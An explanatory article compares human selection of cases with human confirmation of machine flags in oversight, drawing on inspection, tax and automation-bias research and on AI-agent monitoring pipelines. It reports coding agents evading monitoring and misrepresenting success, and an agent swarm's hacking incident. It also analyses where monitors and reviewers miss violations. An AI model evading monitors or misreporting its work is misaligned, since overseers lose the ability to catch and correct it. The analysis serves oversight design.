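# Human selection and human verification in AI oversight: choosing what gets checked versus confirming machine flags

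## How oversight splits choosing cases from checking them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate human activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its success by how much rarer and milder the harms become. One person can oversee every output of a system that makes ten decisions a day.

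Many systems produce far more than anyone can read. In 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by acting on a computer). Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of words or word-pieces long, and about 1.2 million file fragments on an unauthorised message board. METR's investigators had AI read the material, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and then had to consider whether that AI's account was true.

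Long before AI agents existed, tax authorities, environmental inspectorates, cancer screening programmes and social media platforms had more cases than people could closely review. They usually divide the work, so that some process selects cases and a person then reviews them. Deciding which cases get a review is *upstream selection*. Judging a case that someone or something else has put forward is *downstream verification*. An organisation with a few hundred expert hours can use them at either step, and it is not obvious where they do more good. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, lists the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's unsettled questions. A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), recommends "selective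 human oversight" but leaves open when a person should step in, which cases should come first and who should review them.

### The pipeline

The population is every case that oversight should cover. For a company whose coding agents run day and night, that is every action the agents take. A selector picks out some of these cases. It may be a person looking through logs, a written rule, a random draw, or a statistical model that gives each case a *risk score*, a number that ranks cases by how likely they are to be violations. For AI agents, the selector is now often a *monitor*, an AI model that reads another AI system's actions or transcripts and flags the suspicious ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice; the monitor may read the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both. A *flag*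 is a machine's mark that a case may be a violation and should be reviewed.

The selected cases go into a review queue, and the reviewers' working hours limit how many they can open. A reviewer reads each opened case and either confirms a violation or dismisses it. After a confirmed violation, someone stops the agent, reverses its change or closes the security hole it used. Engineers then use the confirmed and dismissed cases as labelled examples to retrain the monitor, or they rewrite the selection rule, which changes what enters the next queue. Cases that nobody opened supply no verdicts, so engineers can base these updates only on cases that were already selected and reviewed.

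Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a similar control loop, in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They distinguish the person who corrects a single output in real time from the people who watch for patterns over days or weeks and recalibrate or retrain the system. The second group handles the feedback step.

Some pipelines act on a flag before a person checks it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for AI models trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, who can only judge afterward whether the classifier was right to step in.

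### Where human discretion can sit

People can pick the cases themselves. For example, an inspector drives past a plant, notices smoke and opens a file, or an engineer reads part of an agent's log because something about it looks off. They narrow down the cases using only their own sense of where the problems are.

People can also write a rule that selects the cases. For example, someone decides that any action that deletes a backup goes to review, and software applies that rule thousands of times. Here too, a person decides what gets checked, but only once, before seeing any of the cases.

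When a machine selects the cases to check, people usually still confirm its flags. They see only the cases it shows them and can only accept or reject each one. When an agent must ask a person to approve every action, there is no selection step. The person sees every action, so the value of this arrangement depends entirely on how carefully they review each one.

Random selection differs from all of these because no human or machine judgment about a case affects whether it is chosen. In a *random audit*, every case has a known probability of review whatever its risk score. Reviewers can therefore use the sample to estimate how common violations are in the whole population, which they can't do from hunches or flags alone.

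The field's usual terms blur these distinctions because they describe how much power a person has over the machine, but not who decided what the person would see. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) defines the standard terms: a human *in command* has ultimate authority over the system, a human *in the loop* takes an active part in its decisions, and a human *on the loop* watches it run and intervenes when needed. A moderator who confirms flags and an engineer who approves each command are both in the loop. Someone on the loop might browse freely or wait for an alarm.

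In a talk that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted that people may monitor every output or only selected samples. She added that the law may always require this monitoring, or an affected person's request may trigger it. She also observed that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems but specifies little about technical design and leaves the choice of suitable measures mainly to the developer.

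### Reach, recognition and the share caught

Four quantities make the arrangements comparable.

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are violations. *Reach*, written *s*, is the share of all violations that enter the review queue. *Recognition*, written *v*, is the chance that a reviewer who sees a violation recognises it. *Precision* is the share of reviewed or flagged cases that are violations.

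Reach measures the selection step and recognition the checking step. A violation counts as caught only if it passes through both, so

share of violations caught = (violations in the queue ÷ all violations) × (violations recognised ÷ violations in the queue) = *s* × *v*.

The number in the queue cancels, so the identity holds for any pipeline in which catching a violation requires a reviewer. Because the two factors multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. If a selector puts 99% of violations in front of reviewers who recognise a tenth of them, the pipeline catches about 10% of all violations.

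Precision multiplied by the number of reviews gives the number of violations in the queue. Dividing that by the total number of violations gives the reach, *s*. An overseer can estimate precision by counting confirmed cases. Reach is harder to know because the total includes violations that nobody has found.

*v* depends on how hard the violations in the queue are to spot, what evidence comes with them and how the case arrived, so it is not a fixed trait of the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling a real signal from noise, and name three preconditions: the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Even an expert reviewer may miss a violation when given a two-line summary of a long transcript, because the summary may leave out the relevant cues.

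The measure *v* also leaves out mistakes about harmless cases, so a reviewer who confirms everything has a perfect *v* of 1 but is useless as a check. A useful comparison therefore also needs to include the share of harmless cases that reviewers wrongly confirm.

### A worked example

Suppose AI agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful (a base rate of 0.1%), and the staff have time for 500 reviews. These numbers and the success rates below are invented for illustration.

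A queue of 500 actions chosen at random would contain 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 harmful actions on average, and about six in ten such queues would contain none.

If an experienced person chooses the 500 instead, and only 4% of the picks are harmful, the queue will contain 20 harmful actions. That is forty times as many as random selection would find on average.

A monitor reads all 100,000 actions instead. Its *sensitivity*, the share of harmful actions it flags, is 80%, and its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless actions it flags by mistake, is 0.42%. It flags 80 harmful actions and about 420 of the 99,900 harmless ones, which almost exactly fills the 500 places in the queue. Its precision is therefore 16%. Even a perfect selector would reach only 20% with a full queue, because there are only 100 harmful actions to find.

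Give the reviewers a recognition of 0.9 in all three cases, and then lower it for the monitor's flags alone:

| Who or what fills the queue | Harmful actions in the queue | Precision | Reach (*s*) | Recognition (*v*) | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A person's picks | 20 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| A monitor | 80 | 16% | 0.80 | 0.9 | 72 |
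| A monitor, inattentive reviewers | 80 | 16% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 12 |

If reviewers are equally good at recognising violations in both arrangements, the monitor's flags lead to 72 confirmed violations and the person's picks to 18. If the people who handle machine flags recognise only 15% of the violations among them, the monitor's 80 become 12, fewer than the person's 18. The two arrangements tie when recognition of machine flags falls to 22.5%, a quarter of 90%, because the monitor selects four times as many violations as the person. Recognition might drop because about five in six of the monitor's flags are false alarms, and a reviewer who did not choose the case has no suspicion of their own to follow up. How far it drops would have to be measured. Comparing selectors alone therefore cannot show where human judgment is better placed, because the answer also depends on how well reviewers recognise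 the violations they are given.

The same calculation applies when a person approves every action. Reach is 1, so the approver needs a recognition of only 0.18 to match the person who picks cases and 0.72 to match the monitor with good reviewers. But the approver must sustain that recognition over 100,000 decisions, 200 times as many as in the other arrangements.

The monitor's lead also depends on reviewers having enough hours to check all its flags. If its false positive rate rose from 0.42% to 1%, it would produce about 1,080 flags, but reviewers would have time for only 500. If they picked flags at random, about 37 harmful actions would reach them instead of 80, even though the monitor would detect the same harmful actions as before.

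The base rate matters as much. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success also in around 2%. A session is longer than a single action, so these figures do not transfer directly. But if 2% of the 100,000 actions were harmful, there would be 2,000 to find, and 500 reviews could catch at most a quarter of them. The same monitor's flags would be right about 80% of the time, five times as often as before, so anyone tracking only precision would think oversight had improved. But the share of harmful actions caught would fall to about 20%, because there would be too few reviewers to check every flag.

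### What is known about a real pipeline

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) assembles figures for the oversight of AI agents working inside Anthropic. Monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. The monitors flag one to two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. That flag rate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

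One flag in 2,000 reaches a person after passing through automated filters and AI-written summaries, so the reviewed flags are not a random sample. Reach here depends on each of these stages, and a pipeline could have a low *s* even if its monitor has excellent sensitivity. Reviewers also have little spare capacity. At 50 reviews a week, they would need nearly two years to clear 5,000 flags from one incident, although a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

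The product *s* × *v* also leaves out time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, but the incident still counts as a catch.

One proposed way to measure what a whole pipeline misses is to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. That miss rate is one minus *s* × *v*. The US Transportation Security Administration already does something similar when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends using planted faults to measure the reviewer separately. It also gives a warning sign that is easier to check, which is that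 an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, likewise treats human oversight as another verification stage whose reliability has to be established.

Nobody has published a test that plants failures to see what human reviewers of AI agents inside the leading companies miss. Pistillo and colleagues say their coworkers at Apollo Research have run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, but they know of no equivalent for the people who review cases after the monitors do. They also warn that planted tests probably overstate everyone's performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

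## When people choose what gets checked

The worked example assumed that an experienced person picks far better than chance. Economists have measured how well staff pick at public agencies where they have long decided for themselves which factory, firm or restaurant to inspect. The staff's picks did better than chance in Gujarat and better than rankings computed from data in Senegal, but worse than such rankings in Boston.

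### What a selector knows, and what bends the choice

People who work in a district learn things that nobody enters in a database. In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) studied restaurant inspections in one city and interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable say over whom to visit. In an earlier draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues quote some of the managers describing risks that a count of past violations leaves out. One pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more visits as the season approaches, because busy kitchens fall behind on hygiene. Another said that a temperature fault is more serious at a small family restaurant, where food may sit out all day, than at a fast-food outlet, where it sits out for 15 or 20 minutes.

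A person can also act on something the first time it comes up. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes how Senegal's tax authority draws up its yearly list of audits. The committee that approves the list can add a firm because someone has denounced it, and a whistle-blower's tip can trigger a surprise audit. A score computed from tax returns doesn't reflect tips unless someone has recorded them as data.

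The same freedom has drawbacks. Registering their Senegalese trial in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) wrote that inspectors' private information could be valuable but that relying on it "opens the door to discrimination". An inspector who may skip any firm can skip a friend's firm, or one that has paid a bribe. The resulting list would look the same as one from an honest inspector who thought the firm was low-risk.

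Habit and convenience can distort the list of what gets checked, even without bad intent. Boston's inspectors tended to associate violations with chains, seafood restaurants and older or cheaper places, according to people involved in the study there. Senegal's tax inspectors avoid firms they have audited recently and firms with low turnover. They almost never picked firms that declared a turnover of less than about 16 million CFA francs (roughly €25,000) a year. Skipping these firms saves effort on those that owe little, but it also misses firms that declare a low turnover because they hide most of their sales.

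Researchers can measure bias directly by having officials judge cases that differ in only one respect. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) showed photographs of properties in Dakar to the officials who value them for tax. The officials valued the same property 31% lower when the description said its owner was retired. Retirement suggests vulnerability in Senegal, although retired owners there have neither cheaper properties nor lower incomes. This was a valuation task, but the same sympathy could lead officials to leave a firm off an audit list.

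### Judgment against chance

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested the value of letting inspectors choose which plants to visit by having some visits assigned at random. They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, in western India, and a sample of 960 industrial plants, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random rather than send them to plants it suspected, but it chose its other inspections as before.

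The extra visits worked by the usual administrative measures, such as citations. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit, or to impose costly penalties. Compliance rose only slightly, and average emissions did not fall significantly.

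Either inspections do little in general, or the extra ones went to the wrong plants. To find out which, the economists built a model in which the regulator receives an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends its inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They took key parameters from the experiment. In the fitted model, half the plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants that look dirtiest may receive ten. The economists then simulated the same number of inspections assigned by the regulator and assigned at random. The regulator's inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the random ones.

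The factor of three is therefore a simulated result, and it assumes that the regulator chooses its visits to achieve abatement. A regulator that chose visits partly for bribes or short drives would fit the model less well. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own picks did, and that finding does not depend on the model.

Beating random selection is also a low bar when a few cases cause much of the harm. Duflo and colleagues judge the regulator's information on pollution to be poor, and conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Gujarat's inspectors chose better than chance even with this poor information, which suggests that a rough idea of where the problems are can help a lot. This result doesn't show whether a computer with the same records, or better ones, would have chosen better still. And because the regulator seldom visits half the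 plants, it has few chances to learn that it has misjudged one of them.

### Judgment against a risk score

More and more tax authorities have such a computer. In a survey by the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, and the Commonwealth Association of Tax Administrators, 80% of authorities had deployed AI-based processes or were close to doing so by the end of 2025. The Centre considers choosing whom to audit one of the more rewarding uses.

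Senegal is a good place to compare the two because its inspectors chose every audit themselves until 2018. Bachas and colleagues then used a risk score to choose about half the audits. For full audits, which a team carries out at the firm's premises for up to a year, tax units picked half the firms and the researchers used the score to pick the other half. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, each method supplied a roughly equal share of the cases, and the researchers drew about a tenth at random.

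The score combined two kinds of warning sign. A *discrepancy* is a contradiction between a firm's tax return and what others report about it, for example when customs records imply more sales than the firm declares. An *anomaly* is a figure that stands out among similar firms, such as an unusually thin profit margin. The final version used four discrepancies and six anomalies. The researchers valued each one by its size and gave more weight to discrepancies, because an anomaly may only reflect a bad year. The total covered four years of returns. They chose the weights by judgment because there were too few digitised results of past audits to train a machine-learning model well, and because they wanted a formula that inspectors could follow.

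According to the current abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), audits selected by the score were less cost-effective than those selected by inspectors. They were also 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion. The economists estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

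The 47% needs some caution because the estimate has changed a lot. An earlier abstract of the same working paper gave 18 points and 89%. The 2022 paper, which relied on partial data, found equivalent rates of evasion under the two methods, with higher fines for the inspectors' picks because those firms were larger. In an abstract from April 2024, Brockmeyer still described the amounts detected as similar. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who checked *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* for the World Bank, reran the code on the original data and reproduced every exhibit in the main part of the paper. That rules out many kinds of error in the current figures, but it doesn't show which way of measuring evasion is best. The direction of the result can be trusted more than its size, because in every version inspectors were more likely to carry out their own picks, and the score-based picks never brought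 in more money overall.

A test in Boston gave the opposite result on prediction. Between February and March 2016, the city's 20 to 30 restaurant inspectors ranked the restaurants in their areas in the order they planned to visit them. One algorithm ranked the same restaurants by their average number of past violations. A second ranked them using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on past violations and data from the review site Yelp. The city merged the top of all three lists, shuffled the result and gave it to the inspectors to work through.

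The city scores a minor violation as 1 point, a critical one as 2 and a direct risk of food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration, as 5. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. Those that either algorithm had ranked highly averaged about 5 points more, equivalent to one extra illness risk per visit. The simple average did about as well as the random forest, though the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

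This comparison has two weaknesses. The inspectors listed restaurants in the order they intended to visit them, so their lists may reflect convenience as well as expected violations. The results also cover only restaurants that inspectors visited. If they visited the dirtier restaurants among the algorithms' suggestions, the algorithms would look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had favoured the algorithms' top-ranked suggestions, but acknowledge that the unvisited restaurants could have been much cleaner.

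### Listed but never opened

In both Senegal and Boston, inspectors who had lost some of the choice over which cases to check regained part of it by leaving some listed cases uninspected. In Boston, inspectors visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the merged lists. They visited 58% of the highly ranked restaurants that came only from their own lists, but only 27% of those that came only from one algorithm and 29% of those that came only from the other. Nearly every inspector showed the same pattern.

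Inspectors most often said they overrode the algorithms because of travel distance, which the algorithms ignored. But Glaeser and colleagues found that an algorithm's suggestion was often closer than the restaurant the inspector drove to next. The inspectors' picks were somewhat more overdue, averaging 181 days since the last inspection against 165 and 153 for the two algorithms, but the difference could be chance. The inspectors found no more of the serious violations and did not favour popular restaurants, where a lapse would affect more people. In the published version, Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to pursue other goals, but did not substantially improve on those goals overall.

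Glaeser and colleagues suspect that Boston's inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb. The restaurants inspectors prioritised had been open for 7.3 years on average, against 1.7 and 3.2 for the algorithms' choices. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, and the kinds of restaurant otherwise differed little. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation, because the city told inspectors only that its data team had added some restaurants, and called the lists a "new way of doing inspections". Cosy relations with owners are also unlikely, since inspectors move to a new area every two years.

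A listed case that nobody opens never reaches a reviewer, so refusals lower reach (*s*) however good the list is. They also complicate the Senegalese result, because

evasion found per listed case = share of listed cases audited × evasion found per audit.

In the preliminary 2022 data, inspectors started 57% of the full audits they had picked themselves (304 of 533) and 44% of those selected by the score (198 of 451). If the rate for their own picks is 57%, the current gap of 17 points puts the rate for the score's list at 40%. Even if every audit found the same amount, the score's list would then yield 30% less per case on it, because inspectors would start a smaller share of those audits.

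The 47% has different implications for targeting depending on whether it includes these undone audits as zeros. If it does, the completed audits need only have yielded about a quarter less each to explain the rest of the gap, which would make the score a mediocre selector that inspectors often ignored. If it covers only completed audits, those yielded 47% less each and the score's full list yielded about 63% less per case, which would make the score a poor selector.

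Inspectors knew which cases the score had selected because their spreadsheets labeled those cases "New methods". Their preference for large firms explains part of their reluctance to start them, but they were less likely to start them at almost every firm size. Giving inspectors the firm's data in readable form, or its main risk flags, made them slightly more likely to start a desk audit but did not significantly change what they found.

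Of the 2,829 desk audits that inspectors began between 2018 and 2020, 2,071 were outside the approved programme. These unplanned audits were about 21 percentage points less likely to uncover evasion than the cases inspectors had proposed at the start of the year. Cases selected by the score were 8 points less likely to do so than the inspectors' proposals, and randomly selected cases were 15 points less likely. The figures are preliminary. They also cover only audits that inspectors chose to start, which makes random selection look better than it was if inspectors skipped the least promising firms it picked. Still, most of the desk audits left to inspectors' discretion were unplanned, and only the planned ones showed an advantage over random selection.

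### Why the results differ

The quality of the data explains much of the difference between Boston and Senegal. Boston had years of inspection results for its restaurants, and a plain average of them was enough to beat the inspectors' lists. Senegal had outside information, such as customs records, for only about 28% of firms. In full audits of firms with such information, the cases chosen by the score were about 10 percentage points more likely to uncover evasion than those chosen by inspectors, but they were about 11 points less likely to do so in full audits of firms without it.

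The Dakar property study supports the same conclusion, in the same country and with the same tax administration. Knebelmann and colleagues could calibrate their algorithms on 4,916 valuations by certified assessors, which approximated the true values. Across 94 neighbourhoods, a formula that combined satellite images with features recorded by officials cut the average valuation error by 45% compared with the officials' own judgment. A version that used no input from officials cut it by 56%. The officials also knew less about their subject than the tax inspectors did about theirs. They undervalued expensive properties even when working from photographs, where they had nothing to gain by it. Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the contrast with the audit study to the inspectors' high skill and the lack of any measure of true evasion to calibrate the score against.

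Where tax records are rich, algorithms may also be better at choosing audits. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, uses Italian tax returns to estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with an algorithm's picks would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. But Knebelmann and colleagues point out that studies of this kind reanalyze past audits. The estimate therefore doesn't account for inspectors who might put off the audits an algorithm picks.

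That matters because who carries out the check makes a large difference. In Senegal, the score's cases went to the auditors whose judgment it had partly replaced, and nothing in their pay or careers rewarded them for working as hard on those cases as on their own. In the 2019 programme they spent an average of 41 days on their own picks and 19 on the score's. Larger firms take longer to audit, so this need not mean neglect, but weaker effort would lower recognition (*v*) for the score's cases and make its targeting look worse than it was. A cleaner experiment would give both sets of cases, unlabelled, to auditors who had chosen neither. In Dakar, the algorithm's valuation did not need an official's agreement, and officials could distort it only by recording a property's features wrongly, which some did.

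When a machine chooses the cases, people still make every later decision. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* reports that selection by the score did not reduce corruption. One plausible reason is that a Senegalese inspector still decides how hard to look and then negotiates the bill with the firm. In the office that handles lawyers, doctors and other professionals, the confirmed amount in full audits averages 57% of the first demand. Firms may have innocent explanations for much of the difference, but a dishonest inspector has as much opportunity for corruption when negotiating the bill as when drawing up the list.

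The studies also measure success differently. The Gujarat study measures pollution avoided, the Senegal study measures money, and the Boston study measures points per visit. In Senegal the choice of measure changes the size of the inspectors' lead, because they picked firms with 50–80% more revenue, and the same rate of evasion produces a larger bill at a larger firm. This preference for larger firms should appeal to an authority that cares about revenue, but it should worry one that wants small firms to believe they might be audited. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, propose a fuller measure for Pakistan that combines the revenue an audit recovers at once, its effect on the tax the person pays in later years, and its cost.

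A ranking formula leaves out some goals. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, found that Boston's algorithms were more likely than its inspectors to rank restaurants serving ethnic cuisine near the top. Past violation counts may also partly reflect how strict earlier inspectors were. An inspector may be right to skip a highly ranked restaurant in such cases, even though this lowers the average number of violations found. This is the best argument for letting people override a ranking, but it is weaker because Boston's inspectors showed no gains on any of the other goals the researchers could measure.

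Few agencies need to choose every case the same way. Bachas and colleagues cite figures from 2011 showing that Britain chose 55% of its tax audits by discretion, 35% by risk score and 10% at random. The Dakar results support dividing the work by type of case. For the cheapest fifth of properties, officials were less likely than the algorithm to set a value too high, and they seemed to make better use of what they learned on site. They came closest to the algorithm's accuracy when they had met the owner or when the property was rented. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government that wants to avoid overcharging the owners of cheap homes should have officials value that fifth and use the algorithm for the rest.

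## When people confirm what a machine has flagged

In the worked example, the monitor did better than a person picking cases as long as reviewers recognised more than 22.5% of the violations it flagged. Whether real reviewers would do so depends partly on how a machine's verdict affects them. Psychologists have studied this effect since the early 1990s, first with pilots and later with radiologists, civil servants and teachers. They have found that some people accept wrong verdicts and others reject correct ones. Separate research has found that people miss things simply because those things are rare.

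*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) traces the usual definition to Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The reviewer uses the machine's answer as a shortcut and examines the case less carefully.

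### How a verdict changes the review

In a classic 1992 demonstration, Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots an automated checklist that recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. As Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of the pilots complied, although cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

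A machine's verdict can anchor reviewers, so that they adjust too little from it even when they notice a problem. It can also lead them to stop searching early, because having an answer gives them less reason to look for evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish *weak* automation bias, in which the operator never consults available contrary evidence, from *strong* automation bias, in which the operator sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Putting the evidence on the reviewer's screen might prevent the weak form but would probably do little about the strong one.

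Their definition of bias excludes cases in which the operator had no reasonable chance to check. A reviewer with three seconds per flag therefore counts as overworked rather than biased, though the pipeline gets the same bad decisions.

Workload matters in less extreme cases too. Kazim and Tomlinson describe research linking automation bias to having several tasks compete for a person's attention. Later work also found it in people doing a single task, especially when the machine's answer was hard to verify. Too little work may also increase it, because people stop putting in effort. A flag on an agent's transcript is similarly hard to verify when the reviewer must read thousands of lines to check it.

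Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An *error of commission* is following a wrong output, as the pilots did when they shut down the working engine. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a pilot relying on autopilot may miss a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

In a queue of flags, a reviewer commits an error of commission by confirming a violation that never happened. This harms whoever the flag accuses but does not lower recognition (*v*), which excludes mistakes about harmless cases. An error of omission might be missing a second violation that the monitor left unmarked in the same transcript. It might also be failing to open an entire session because the monitor didn't flag it, which reduces reach (*s*). Wrongly accepting reassuring output, such as a note that a transcript looks safe, does lower recognition.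 The damage from automation bias therefore depends on what the machine proposed.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from a machine's errors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a score suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI, but that experienced pilots made more errors of omission in a later study.

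Both kinds of error can appear in one task. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, report that readers' misses and false alarms both increase when the software fails. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found fewer misses when people searched the image before seeing the marks.

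Feedback doesn't always correct a false verdict either. The psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The physicians could see who recovered, and the classification made no difference to recovery, but Viñas told Digital Health Insights that they still failed to notice the error. In a second experiment the treatment had no effect, and physicians didn't notice that either. Lay people had performed similarly in an earlier study.

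### A wrong score with an AI label

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether reviewers miss a wrong answer more often when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a colleague. They studied 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a subject they taught, with a checklist marking each of five answers as right or wrong, so anyone could work out the fair mark. The exercise came with a proposed score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

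Some teachers saw a student who had four answers right and deserved an 8, which made the score harsh, while the others saw one who had one answer right and deserved a 2, which made it lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the score to either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

When the proposed score was harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark under the colleague label and 1.59 points under the AI label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the proposed score was lenient, the average gap was 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due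 to chance.

The label explains only a small part of the problem. The proposed score was off by 3 points, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still gave marks 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark, even with a checklist. Anchoring probably accounts for much of this error, but no group marked the same exercises without a proposed score, so it is unclear how much.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, the AI's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores and its perceived responsibility for about 47%, with some overlap between the two. But teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both scenarios, which is odd if this explanation is right. They gave these ratings after marking, so the marking may have influenced the ratings. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but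 still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou acknowledged the contradiction between teachers' attitudes and behaviour: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their comparison groups, so this is weak evidence for choosing reviewers by age or training.

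A harsh score is the closest thing to a flag in this experiment, because both are judgments that someone did badly. If the pattern carries over, reviewers will let a machine's mistaken flag stand more often than a colleague's. But each teacher judged only one exercise and had the information needed to correct its score on the same page. Reviewers in a real queue have many more cases, and harder ones, which could make them more deferential or more suspicious.

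### The cost of disagreeing

Agreeing with a machine often takes one click, while disagreeing may require an explanation or a corrected answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of this difference. They had 2,784 online participants check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors.

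Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Some, chosen at random, also had to type the right value for each figure they marked as incorrect. The researchers varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a £0.75 bonus. They scored everyone on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

People made fewer corrections when they had to type them. They let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. In the 2025 preprint, Beck and colleagues report 68% accuracy with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and no difference once they controlled for other factors. The extra work therefore made people less willing to disagree with the AI but no less accurate overall. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An overseer who would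 rather investigate ten harmless cases than miss one harmful one should not make disagreement harder.

In a queue of flags, agreeing with the machine may take more work than disagreeing. Confirming a violation can mean stopping an agent, writing a report and defending the decision to the agent's user, while dismissing the flag takes a click. The reluctance to take on extra work that Beck and colleagues measured would then lead reviewers to dismiss true flags, which lowers recognition. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another correct its mistakes, so that nobody creates work for themselves by disagreeing.

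The kind of error mattered much more than the typing. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. That is not far above the 22.5% at which the monitor in the worked example loses its advantage. Participants were not experts in emissions reporting, and specialists might do better.

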